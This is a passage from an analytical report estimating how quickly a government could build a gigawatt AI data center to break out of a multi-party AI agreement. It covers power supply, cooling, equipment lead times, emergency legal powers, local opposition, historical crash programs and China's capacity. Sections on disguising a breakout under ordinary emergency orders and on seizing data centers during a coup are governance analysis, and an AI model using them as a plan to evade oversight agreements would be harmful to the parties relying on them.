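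The best users to cut off are large, steady and close to the site. An aluminum smelter that makes 500,000 tons a year draws about 800 MW day and night, at roughly 14 megawatt-hours per ton. Opening a few switches would free nearly all of that power. The smelter could not easily restart, because the metal in its cells begins to harden within hours. Other factories are usually smaller. The first phase of the chipmaker TSMC's plant in Arizona will draw 200 MW and the biggest American battery factories draw about 115 MW, according to Gillett. Freeing a gigawatt would therefore take five plants like TSMC's or nine battery factories.

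Cutting off towns is a poor way to get steady power. Osmonbekov equates a gigawatt with 750,000 American homes, while Gillett's figures imply about 260,000. The two are consistent if Osmonbekov's figure refers to average use and Gillett's to peak use. A government that cut off 260,000 homes would then free a gigawatt on a hot afternoon but only about a third of that on average. To free a steady gigawatt, it would have to cut off about three times as many homes, and still more at night. Grid operators can make cuts of this size, as ERCOT did during the winter storm of February 2021, when it ordered cuts that reached 20 GW. But each neighborhood circuit carries only a few megawatts, so the operator would have to cut off many circuits, and many also serve hospitals or water pumps that it would want to keep running.

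Cutting off other users frees generating capacity at once, but the local network may still be unable to deliver the electricity. Shutting down a smelter 200 miles away does not help if the lines between it and the AI site are already full. Voltage also drops along heavily loaded lines, and beyond a certain load it collapses. Crews can raise that limit by installing equipment that supports the voltage near the site, which is quicker than building a new line. If the bottleneck is local, cutting off local users removes it. In the earlier example, switching off 200 MW of the town's demand would let a single line supply the data center and the rest of the town.

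A government in a hurry could also ignore the rule that the network must survive the loss of any one line. The data center in the example could then draw its full 300 MW without an upgrade or a permanent cut to the town's supply. If a line failed at peak demand and the operator did not cut 200 MW of demand quickly enough, the second line would disconnect too, and both the town and the data center would lose power. A state might accept that risk for a few months of training, because training can survive an outage.

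The site would still need a substation that can handle a gigawatt. Without one, the government would have to build a line to the nearest strong point on the grid and find the transformers and breakers, even if it had the legal power to cut off every other customer (see "What a government can speed up by compulsion"). It could avoid most of this work by building next to a smelter or a large power plant. A smelter's transformers may have the wrong output voltage for a data center, so the builder might have to replace some. At a power plant, the site could take electricity before it entered the wider grid, leaving less for other customers. A state with a large grid and a few suitable transformers in stock could probably connect such a site within months. If it had to order the transformers, it would probably wait about a year even at the front of the queue, or two to three years if it waited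 the current average time.

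## Removing the heat and installing the machines

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Chips do no mechanical work, so the energy that switches their transistors warms the silicon and wiring. IT equipment gives off about one kilowatt of heat for every kilowatt of electricity it uses (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*). A site with 1 GW of IT power has to remove about a gigawatt of heat for as long as its chips run.

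### From the chip to the outside air

Coolant, often water mixed with about 25 percent glycol, flows through metal "cold plates" on the chips and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. In the heat exchanger, the coolant and the building's water flow on opposite sides of thin metal sheets. Heat passes through the metal, but the liquids never mix, which keeps dirt from the building's pipes out of the cold plates.

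CDUs vary widely in size. At Colossus 1, each Supermicro rack holds 64 chips with its own CDU beneath them, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. The equipment maker Trane offers CDUs with capacities of up to 14 MW, enough for more than 100 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

Trane's *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1GW AI Factory*, a design for a site in Albuquerque, New Mexico, gives typical temperatures. Coolant enters the servers at 30°C and leaves at 40°C, while the building's water warms from 26°C to 36°C. Removing a gigawatt of heat with a 10-degree rise takes about 24 cubic meters of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The water circulates, so the site does not consume it. Roughly a tenth of the heat bypasses the cold plates and warms the air in the hall. Fans blow that air across a second set of water-filled coils.

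The last step is the hardest in hot weather. Heat flows by itself only from a warmer place to a cooler one, so water at 36°C cannot lose heat to air at 40°C, the highest outdoor temperature in Trane's design. A chiller solves this by compressing a refrigerant until it is hotter than the air.

### Chillers, dry coolers and cooling towers

Air-cooled chillers use no water and work almost anywhere, but their compressors draw a lot of power. Trane calculates that cooling the liquid and the air with separate loops would save a 1 GW site 35 MW, or 14 percent of the cooling system's power. That implies the two-loop system would still draw about 215 MW.

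A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans and no refrigeration. It uses the least power, but the water it returns is always several degrees warmer than the outside air. If the gap is 8 degrees, a dry cooler can supply water at 26°C only when the air is at 18°C or below. Trane's CDUs can work with building water as warm as 41°C, which would raise the outside air limit to 33°C if the servers can run on coolant that warm.

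Evaporation in a cooling tower can cool the remaining water to near or even below air temperature. Water-cooled chillers that use these towers remove about seven units of heat for each unit of electricity, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Towers work best in dry air, which makes deserts suitable, but water is often scarce there.

| | Air-cooled chillers | Dry coolers | Water-cooled chillers and towers |
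|---|---|---|---|
| Power to remove 1 GW of heat | About 215 MW | Fans and pumps only, a few percent of the heat | About 140 MW, plus fans and pumps |
| Water use | None | None | Millions of gallons a day |
| Climate limits | Trane's run from -29°C to 54°C, less efficiently in heat | Air must be several degrees cooler than the water supplied | Less effective in humid air |
| Delivery in 2026 | 26 to 40 weeks | Probably similar | 20 to 43 weeks |

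The delivery times come from *Supply chain* (2026), by the construction consultancy Linesight. The first range covers cooling equipment generally in the United States and Canada, and the last covers chillers and towers worldwide. For air-cooled chillers in Europe, Linesight gives 36 to 40 weeks, slightly less than in 2025. Large generators take much longer, at 100 weeks or more. A builder that orders cooling equipment on the day it decides to build can expect delivery in six to nine months.

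Air-cooled chillers are also simpler to install. They arrive as complete, tested machines, while cooling towers need a second system of pipes and a large water supply. A builder in a hurry may accept the chillers' higher electricity use in exchange.

### Cooling one gigawatt

The cooling system must also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. If they add 5 percent, a site with 1 GW of IT power has to remove 1,050 MW. Each air-cooled chiller in Trane's design has a capacity of 2.9 MW, so the site would need 363 of them, or about 400 with a tenth more as spares.

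Recent sites have used smaller machines. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 in September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 MW. At that rate, a gigawatt would need about 600. Larger chillers are coming, and Megaproject's *Johnson Controls Highlights Data Center Cooling Innovations at AHR 2026* describes a 3.5 MW model. For a gigawatt, 300 of these would be enough, not counting spares.

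An evaporative design needs fewer machines. Water-cooled chillers can be as large as 15 or 20 MW, so 70 of the 15 MW size would be enough. The cooling towers must also remove about 150 MW of heat from the chillers' own electricity use, for a total of 1,200 MW. At Google's Omaha site, seven towers can handle about 210 MW, or 30 MW each, according to Epoch AI. At that size, the gigawatt site would need 40 towers.

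Evaporating a kilogram of water at about 30°C absorbs 2.43 megajoules, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

water evaporated per day = 1,200 MW × 86,400 s ÷ 2.43 MJ per kg = 43 million kg, or about 11 million gallons

Operators also drain some of the water to keep minerals from building up. If they drain a fifth of what they take in, the site needs about 14 million gallons a day. Actual use would be somewhat lower, especially in cold weather, because part of the heat warms the air directly.

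Johnson Controls, another equipment maker, similarly says that dropping the towers from its design for up to 1 GW would save more than 12 million gallons a day, according to BriefGlance's *Johnson Controls Expands AI Data Center Cooling Blueprint with Air-Cooled Chiller Guide*. A local estimate for Colossus 1 is lower. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, reports that the Memphis utility expected the site to use up to 1 million gallons a day and 150 MW, equivalent to up to 6.7 million gallons a day per gigawatt. The utility made this forecast a year before the first large towers appeared there.

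Fourteen million gallons a day would supply the homes in a city of about 175,000 people. That is a tiny fraction of the 100 billion gallons American farms use each day, so the difficulty is getting enough water to the site, which needs a river, a large aquifer or a wastewater plant nearby, and the pipes to reach it. A government could avoid the problem by choosing air-cooled chillers.

### How cooling changes the power supply

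The choice of cooling largely determines the PUE, and therefore how much electricity a site must secure. The table uses Google's 2025 average PUE and the two values Epoch AI assumes for peak demand. The turbines are the 35 MW type described earlier, and the table doesn't include spares.

| PUE | Facility power for 1 GW of IT power | Turbines needed | IT power from a 1 GW supply |
|---|---|---|---|
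| 1.09 | 1,090 MW | 32 | 917 MW |
| 1.2 | 1,200 MW | 35 | 833 MW |
| 1.4 | 1,400 MW | 40 | 714 MW |

With a fixed supply of 1 GW, lowering the PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 frees 119 MW for computing. That is enough to power about 140,000 H100e at the efficiency of Colossus 2's chips.

The builder needs enough power for the hottest hour of the year. Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that peak cooling in Memphis adds 40 percent to the power requirement, and that taking generators offline for servicing adds another 20 to 25 percent (Patel, *Elon Musk*). He put the total at roughly 1 GW of generation for 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. SpaceX's prospectus gives 220 MW for 110,000 of them, so 330,000 would draw 660 MW, and Musk's two additions would raise that to between 1.1 and 1.2 GW. If the prospectus leaves out networking, as Epoch AI believes, the requirement is higher. A government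 that planned only for its servers' power could have little more than half the generators it needed.

Comparing designs by PUE can be misleading. Operators normally count the power used by server fans as IT power, so replacing the fans with liquid cooling can raise the PUE even as the site's total electricity use falls.

### Opening early with rented cooling

Rental companies keep chillers on trailers for factories and large buildings whose own cooling has failed. Crews park them outside, connect hoses to the building's water loop and supply them with power. Trane (2026) rents air-cooled units of up to 2 MW, so 70 of the largest could cool the first 139 MW at Colossus 1.

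xAI used this method there. According to Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*, it leased a quarter of the country's mobile cooling capacity after builders had quoted 18 to 24 months for a new facility. The article does not give that capacity in megawatts. If the leased machines cooled the whole first cluster, the national fleet could handle only about 560 MW, too little for a gigawatt site even if one builder rented all of it. Rented cooling can open the first hall of a large campus or a whole small site, but the rest must wait for permanent equipment.

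Cooling is most likely to be the bottleneck where power arrives unusually fast. A site that rents turbines or takes over a smelter's power supply may have electricity months before chillers ordered on the same day arrive, whereas a two-year wait for a grid connection leaves plenty of time to order them. Colossus 2 was probably short of cooling in this way in early 2026. It had about 350 MW of cooling when Musk announced that it had reached a gigawatt, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The gap may return in February 2027, when Epoch AI expects the site to have enough power for about 1.5 GW of IT equipment but permanent cooling for only about 1.39 GW. Epoch AI suggests mobile coolers could cover the difference.

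When cooling falls short, chips slow down or switch off to avoid damage. A short power failure can have the same effect even if batteries keep the servers running. Trane's chillers take 160 seconds after an outage to return to 80 percent of full load. To absorb a gigawatt of heat for that long, a site would need about 3,800 cubic meters (a million gallons) of cold water in tanks. A builder that accepted occasional interruptions could leave the tanks out.

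### Installing and connecting the racks

Crews can prepare much of the liquid cooling system before any chips arrive. They flush dirt and metal shavings out of the pipes, check for leaks under pressure and test the cooling with load banks, which are heaters that stand in for the servers. Faults are cheaper to repair at this stage, because a leak once the chips are in place could ruin a rack worth several million dollars.

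At the ratios used earlier for Nvidia's GB200 servers, 1 GW of IT power supports about 574,000 chips, or about 8,000 racks of 72. The racks arrive largely assembled. Workers roll each one into place, connect its power and join its hoses to the coolant pipes with couplings that seal when disconnected. A lack of couplings can cause delays, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported shortages of them in early 2025.

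Network cabling takes longer than plumbing because there are so many connections. According to Lockwood, every chip at Colossus 1 has its own 400-gigabit network link, and the switches form three layers. If each layer can carry the full traffic, the 100,000 chips need about 300,000 links, though some cables may carry more than one link. Technicians label each cable, plug both ends into the right ports and test the connection. They then update the servers' software, run calculations with known answers and start small training jobs before using the whole cluster.

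NVIDIA (2024) says training at Colossus 1 began 19 days after the first rack arrived on the floor. Those 19 days exclude the earlier work on power, pipes and the building, and not all 100,000 chips were necessarily running by the end of them. According to Epoch AI's dates, the site had 25,000 chips running three weeks before it had 100,000.

If training began with those 25,000 chips, crews had installed about 390 racks in 19 days, or 20 a day. If all 1,560 racks were in place by then, the rate was about 80 a day. Installing the 8,000 racks of a gigawatt site would take 13 months at the slower rate and just over three at the faster one. Crews can work in several halls at once, so a large site should be able to match the faster rate if the racks arrive quickly enough.

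Later sites with Nvidia's 72-chip racks took longer to start. Abilene's first building, which holds about 800 racks, took more than three months, from the first deliveries in June 2025 to full operation in late September. Colossus 2 took two to three months, but it was also waiting for power. Three months for the first large building is a safer assumption than 19 days.

### Failures when a cluster first runs

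Some faults appear only when thousands of servers work together. Buntz reports that xAI's engineers found servers with mismatched firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine. They also unplugged network cables one after another to find the source of instability. Cosmic rays occasionally flipped a bit in memory and caused random errors. Because the chips work in step, one bad server can stop or corrupt the whole run.

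New chips also fail more often at first. Musk told Patel that xAI's were quite reliable after the early failures. But a large enough cluster has frequent failures even when its chips are reliable. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes. Operators keep spare servers ready to take over.

A new cluster runs inefficiently until it is debugged. This probably takes longer with a new type of chip, because the first large customer finds many of the design and software faults. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dean and Patel, 2025) estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, but doesn't include debugging time. A state that installed its own newly designed chips after a breakout should expect more trouble than xAI had with H100s, which other companies had already used for over a year.

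### Workers

Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Dean and Patel put the workforce for the 1.2 GW campus at more than 5,000. The workers include electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and heavy equipment operators. The United States has about 8 million construction workers and 800,000 electricians, so even if half the people at Abilene were electricians, they would be only 0.3 percent of the country's electricians.

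Labor becomes a national constraint when many sites are built at once. Dean and Patel calculate that at Abilene's ratio, 100 GW of data centers would take 417,000 workers. For a single breakout site, the harder task is to get a few thousand people with the right skills to one place and house them. Small conversions may need more workers per megawatt. Helios had 1,350 workers at its peak for 133 MW of IT power, or about 10 per megawatt, compared with about 6 at Abilene. At the Helios ratio, a state that converted a gigawatt of small sites at once would need about 10,000 workers.

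Hiring more people speeds up work that crews can do in parallel, such as wiring separate halls, but does little for steps that must happen in order, such as finishing the pipes in a cooling loop before testing it. Engineers who can start up a large cluster are also much scarcer than electricians, and a country that has never built one would have to train them or hire them from abroad.

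## What a government can speed up by compulsion

Private builders wait for permits, grid studies, equipment and sometimes court rulings. A government can override some of these steps and jump the queue for others, but it can't make a factory deliver a transformer that hasn't been built, so the time it saves depends on what causes the delay.

| Cause of delay | Examples | What a government can do | What remains |
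|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and consent | Permits, grid queues, lawsuits, local votes | Waive the rule, overrule the objector or build first | Days or weeks, plus the risk of a court order |
| Competition for scarce equipment | Large turbines (3 to 5 years), large transformers (about 2.5 years) | Put its order first or take a finished unit | The time the factory needs to make the item |
| Manufacturing and physical work | Drying transformer coils, testing cooling loops | Add crews and shifts, skip some tests | Most of the original time |

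Delays in getting consent vary the most. Texas approved the permit for Abilene's power plant in six days. In 2014, federal regulators approved the Constitution Pipeline, which would carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York, but New York refused it a water permit in 2016. The 125-mile line was still unfinished in October 2026, when the federal government offered $42 million toward it.

A government could also compel manufacturers to fill its orders first. That could cut its wait for a transformer from about two and a half years to about one. Priority could save even more time on gas turbines. A gigawatt site needs roughly 1.2 GW of them, which is about three weeks of GE Vernova's current output, so filling that order first would delay other customers by only about that long. Large turbines could still take 18 months to install. Smaller aeroderivative turbines would be quicker. The site would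 need 24 of them, and GE Vernova shipped 16 in the second quarter of 2026. If a government took every unit at that rate, the last would ship after four and a half months and could be running six months after that.

That would provide a gigawatt of electricity in under a year if the government could take machines already in production. Cooling, switchgear and rack installation would probably make the whole project take more than a year. xAI's Colossus 2 took 13 to 15.5 months to reach the same size, with a friendly state regulator and rented turbines. Compulsion would therefore help a state match xAI's pace without needing the same luck, but probably not beat it by much.

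### Priority orders

The main American tool for getting equipment ahead of other buyers is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under Title I, a company must accept an order that carries a government priority rating and fill it before ordinary orders. The act also protects the company from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) sets out the legal tests, which are fairly loose. The president can give a contract priority if he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", which the Defense Production Act defines to include energy production. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the government must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defense. A separate provision for orders meant to maximize domestic energy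 supplies requires a finding that the work could not reasonably go ahead without them. The Energy Department has long held these powers over energy, and the new rule, due for publication on December 4, 2026, lets the Interior Department use them too.

Turbines and transformers fit these tests easily. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, the policy researcher Arnab Datta describes a president declaring AI a national security priority and requiring manufacturers to fill data centers' turbine contracts first. There is a precedent in energy. In January 2001 the government used the act to make gas suppliers keep selling to a nearly bankrupt California utility. The act was also a routine tool during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government invoked it more than 100 times, according to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

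In 2026 the Trump administration has mostly used a different part of the act, Title III, which provides funding. In April, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) declared transformers, circuit breakers and core steel essential to national defense and authorized purchases and financing to expand their production. Mondaq's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that these determinations do not directly require companies to do anything.

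Defense Production Act funding is small for this industry. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund, about 7 percent of the cost of one gigawatt-scale AI data center excluding IT hardware. Up to $425 million is for 13 coal plants. Another $50 million will support a transmission upgrade in Virginia and West Virginia that should add 290 MW of capacity in two years. When the program began, a manufacturers' representative told Utility Dive that the real question was how much money there was.

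The act no longer includes a general power to seize property. Berg and Ho suggest that a national AI project could use the act to requisition electricity from nearby power plants, but Congress let the power to seize equipment and supplies expire by 1953, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. An order allocating a plant's output might have a similar effect, though the plant's owner could challenge the order in court.

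Congress can also end priority orders by letting the act expire. Most of it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A stopgap bill moved the date to December 11 (the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026)) and became law in early September (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The act had already lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew it for five years but allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency (the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026)). That limit might do little to restrict priority orders for energy, because the president declared a national energy emergency in January 2025.

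A priority rating also loses value as more buyers get one. Suppose a factory makes 10 transformers a month and has 200 on order. If a government moves five to the front, it gets them in about two weeks and everyone else waits two weeks longer. If agencies obtain ratings for 100, the last of those takes ten months to arrive. Something like this happened early in the Second World War, when American agencies gave so many military orders top ratings that the ratings no longer determined which came first. The government then began allocating steel, copper and aluminum directly. Ratings could therefore speed up one AI site much more easily than a program of 50.

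### Emergency orders over electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run, utilities to deliver electricity and grid operators to make temporary connections. The secretary can use it during a war or after finding that an emergency exists, for example because of a sudden increase in demand.

The government has used this authority on data centers several times in 2026, each time to reduce their use of the grid. In January it let the Texas grid operator call on their backup generators during a winter storm. In May it allowed the same in PJM, the large eastern grid, as a last resort before or during rolling blackouts (Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026)). A third order covered a heat wave from June 30 to July 3. PJM had asked for it to apply to sites with a peak load of at least 50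 MW (The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026)).

A government could also use this tool to make other large users run their own generators, leaving more grid power for one favored site. The Energy Department estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026), and one gigawatt is less than 3 percent of that. But most backup generators burn diesel and their owners bought them for short outages, so they are better suited to covering peak hours than to running through a training run of several months.

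Using the section for months at a time is legally risky. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open past its retirement date, then kept renewing the order. On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court struck down the first order 3 to 0 (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges objected that the department's broad definition of an emergency would let the federal government intervene often, without support in the law (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

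The ruling would make it hard to treat the planned demand of a new AI site as an emergency in peacetime. But it came almost 16 months after the first order, and the plant ran throughout. Colossus 2 went from bare ground to nearly a gigawatt of IT power in less time than the case took. The ruling also left some disputes over the plant unsettled (Jones, 2026, *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits DOE Emergency Power*).

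Courts can move much faster when they see a reason to. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure on June 2. A government that openly took over power plants or data centers without clear authority should expect courts to act about as quickly.

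### Federal land and environmental review

Building on federal land avoids many state and local land-use permits. Ben Della Rocca, who led the Biden White House's work on AI infrastructure, told ChinaTalk that this was the main attraction of military and Energy Department sites. But leasing them triggers the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. IFP, a think tank, proposed in 2025 that the government create "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of 5 GW or more, on federal land or near nuclear and retiring coal plants, and use the Defense Production Act to speed up permits there.

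The Trump administration has adopted part of this approach. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the president ordered agencies to shorten reviews for large data centers. The Interior Department had already announced emergency procedures that cut a full environmental study of an energy project from as much as two years to about 28 days. In May 2025 the Supreme Court made such studies easier to defend by telling judges to defer to agencies on how much to examine.

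A court can still cancel an approval if the agency skipped a required step. A faster study doesn't remove the need for an air permit, which is the issue in the NAACP's case against xAI. Power lines and pipelines usually cross land that the federal government doesn't own. The three American campuses that have reached a gigawatt are all on private land, so there is no evidence yet that federal sites are faster at that scale.

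### Local opposition

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution.

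Votes are most likely where a project has already angered people, so the places that voted are not a random sample. Even so, a result this lopsided suggests that a government would often have to override local voters instead of persuading them. State legislatures can usually overrule towns, and the federal government can use its own land or force private owners to sell theirs.

A builder that needs only one site can also go somewhere with less opposition, as xAI did when it put turbines in Mississippi after Memphis objected to them. Opposition is therefore a weak barrier to a single breakout site. It would matter more to a government that wanted dozens of sites or needed a particular substation or pipeline route.

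### Three crash programs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had unusually strong claims on American industry. In September 1942 its director, General Leslie Groves, won the right to use AAA, the emergency priority rating that ranked above all others. AAA was too disruptive to use for routine orders, which did not get the next-highest rating, AA-1, until July 1944. A high rating could not overcome the shortage of copper, so the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury for its electromagnets.

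Oak Ridge got electricity fairly quickly. In June 1943, crews began building a 238 MW coal plant there for K-25, a uranium enrichment factory, and the plant's first generators were running the following spring. But K-25 was not ready for uranium until January 1945, because the project had struggled to make the factory's fine metal filters. For about nine months, most of the power plant's capacity was not needed, and Groves used some of the plant's steam in another enrichment plant.

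An AI site could likewise have power available before its specialised hardware. The army also cleared the land by giving some families two weeks to leave, which few governments could do in peacetime. Oak Ridge's total demand peaked at roughly 300 MW, less than a third of what a gigawatt AI site needs. Those 300 MW were about 1 percent of the country's electricity in 1945, whereas a gigawatt is about 0.2 percent today.

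Egypt is a better guide to building power plants at the scale AI needs. After severe blackouts in 2014, its government signed a contract with the German manufacturer Siemens in June 2015 for three gas plants of 4.8 GW each. The first 4.8 GW was available about 18 months later, from gas turbines that ran while crews were still installing the steam turbines. The full 14.4 GW opened in July 2018, 37 months after the contract was signed, though the advertised building time was 27.5 months.

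Berg and Ho cite Egypt's project as evidence that a government can build gas plants very quickly. Egypt could do so partly because turbine makers had spare capacity. The market for large turbines was so weak that Siemens announced about 6,900 job cuts in 2017, mostly in its power businesses. The same order today would face a wait of three to five years. Egypt also relied on foreign loans and German export guarantees, which a state that had just broken an AI agreement might not get.

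Germany's first terminal for liquefied natural gas, at Wilhelmshaven, is the most recent of the three. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced the plan on February 27, 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the terminal opened on December 17. In May, parliament passed a law that limited legal challenges to such terminals and, under certain conditions, waived their environmental impact assessments. The builders extended an existing jetty and moored a rented ship there to turn the liquid back into gas. The terminal can supply about 5 billion cubic meters a year, enough to run nearly 2 GW of small turbines.

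| Project | Capacity | Decision or start | First operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge power plant | 238 MW | Construction, June 1943 | Spring 1944 | About 10 months |
| Egypt, first stage | 4,800 MW | Contract, June 2015 | End of 2016 | About 18 months |
| Wilhelmshaven | Gas for about 1,900 MW | Announcement, February 2022 | December 2022 | Under 10 months |

Wilhelmshaven comes closest to a breakout, because the government removed the legal delays and rented the ship, the part that takes longest to build. xAI did much the same with turbines on trailers. But Germany outbid other countries for one of only about 50 such ships in the world, and it only had to build a connection to a working gas network. A gigawatt of computing needs far more equipment. None of the three projects involved anything like the thousands of server racks and network links in an AI cluster, so they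 are better evidence about power and fuel than about the whole facility.

### Foreign suppliers, sanctions and war

A government's priority order binds only companies under its jurisdiction. The US government can order GE Vernova's American factories to change their schedules, but a South Korean transformer manufacturer can refuse. This limit matters even for a country with a large industry, such as the United States, which imports most of its large transformers.

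In August 2026 the American president signed an order to protect the power grid from foreign threats (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026). Lawyers expect its limits on imported equipment to make projects slower and more expensive (Law360, *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos*). Companies said that judging equipment by its origin instead of its function threatens investment (Trabish, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, 2026). A president could probably exempt a favored project, but the order may still discourage the suppliers that project needs.

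Sanctions can delay a power project without stopping it. The European Union banned sales of power equipment to Crimea after Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014. In 2017 Siemens found that four gas turbines it had sold for a plant in southern Russia had ended up at two plants in Crimea. It halted deliveries to Russian state-controlled customers, so Russia lost a supplier it would need for later plants and repairs. The two Crimean plants, with about 940 MW in total, reached full capacity in March 2019, five years after the annexation.

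Sanctions would probably disrupt an AI site more, because it needs parts from many more companies. A state could reduce the risk by stockpiling turbines, transformers and chillers before it broke an agreement. The stockpile would cost little compared with the chips, but outsiders might notice it.

War can interrupt supplies and expose the site to attack. In the Carnegie study's scenarios, the war with Iran adds six months to a year to construction in the Emirates. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could keep Nvidia from delivering the hardware for an American project. A gigawatt site is also an easy target, since it may depend on one substation or one gas pipeline.

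### Workers

The Defense Production Act's priority powers exclude contracts of employment, so a president cannot use them to send electricians to a site. The act's power to settle labor disputes has expired, as has its power to seize equipment. Another law lets the government ask a court to suspend for 80 days a strike that endangers national health or safety, but individual workers may still quit. After the Supreme Court ended the government's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, steelworkers struck for 53 days.

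High pay can solve most of the recruitment problem for ordinary trades. The Abilene project attracted thousands of people to a small Texas city, and a government could pay more. The engineers who start up a large cluster are harder to replace. If many of them disapproved of the project, they could leave or work slowly, and a supervisor without their skills would struggle to tell deliberate delay from a genuine technical fault.

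### A lawful emergency and a power grab

A government that acts openly and legally has to make findings, write contracts and answer lawsuits, which can take weeks or months. In return it gets willing suppliers, because they know that the government will pay, that the law protects them when they break other contracts, and that the next government is unlikely to prosecute them for obeying.

Multi-keyholder control might also have to work against a leader or faction trying to take power at home. Such a leader or faction could ignore judges and use soldiers to clear a site, but would need thousands of workers and hundreds of suppliers to cooperate for about a year without knowing who would be in charge at the end. Foreign companies could suspend deliveries, and state governments and utilities might refuse to help.

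Coups usually succeed or fail much sooner than a new data center could be built. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, right-wing officers seized Berlin, but officials at the central bank refused to give them money and a general strike cut off the city's electricity and transport. The coup collapsed within five days. Plotters who wanted AI during a takeover would do far better to seize a data center that was already running. A new one would be useful only once they had secured control of the government.

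A leader already in office who plans to break the rules later is a more serious risk, because they could start the site under ordinary emergency powers. A priority order for turbines would look like many other energy measures, so suppliers and workers would have no special reason to refuse. The building, power and cooling might be nearly finished by the time the leader openly defied the law or the agreement. The other keyholders would then have much less warning than the construction time suggests, unless they had treated the first priority orders as a possible start of the breakout.

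## China's electricity supply and its pace of building

China's government would need few special powers to build a large AI site. It already plans the power system, owns the companies that run the grid and decides which regions should host data centers. China also adds power plants faster than any other country. Yet the best-documented Chinese AI campus, Huawei's site at Horinger, took 34 months to reach 170 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of facility power in less than half that time.

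### Nameplate and firm capacity

China had 4,040 GW of generating capacity at the end of June 2026, 10.8 percent more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). The official figure for the end of October was 4,160 GW, up 10.9 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). Capacity therefore grew by about 410 GW in a year, which is more than half of peak summer electricity demand in the United States.

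These are nameplate capacities, and most of the growth is in solar and wind. The table compares October 2026 with the figures for October 2025 in China Daily's *China's installed power capacity up 17.3% by October end* (2025). The shares of capacity available on a summer evening are rough assumptions.

| Source | Oct 2025 | Oct 2026 | Growth | Share available on a summer evening | Firm growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
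| Solar | 1,140 GW | 1,330 GW | 190 GW | 0% | 0 GW |
| Wind | 590 GW | 710 GW | 120 GW | 10% | 12 GW |
| Coal, gas, hydro, nuclear and other | 2,020 GW | 2,120 GW | 100 GW | 85% | 85 GW |
| Total | 3,750 GW | 4,160 GW | 410 GW | | 97 GW |

On these assumptions, firm capacity grew by about 100 GW, a quarter of the nameplate growth. Batteries, which the table leaves out, can move some midday solar power into the evening. A drought would reduce hydropower's contribution.

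A hundred gigawatts is still more than China needed, since its peak demand rose by roughly 40 GW from the previous summer's record, to 1,551 GW on July 14, 2026. Non-fossil sources made up 62 percent of capacity in May, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026), which leaves about 1,520 GW of fossil-fuel plants. Those plants alone could almost meet the record peak if all of them were running. Mysteel, a commodities data company, gives a similar figure of 1,510 GW for thermal plants, most of them coal-fired, in October 2025.

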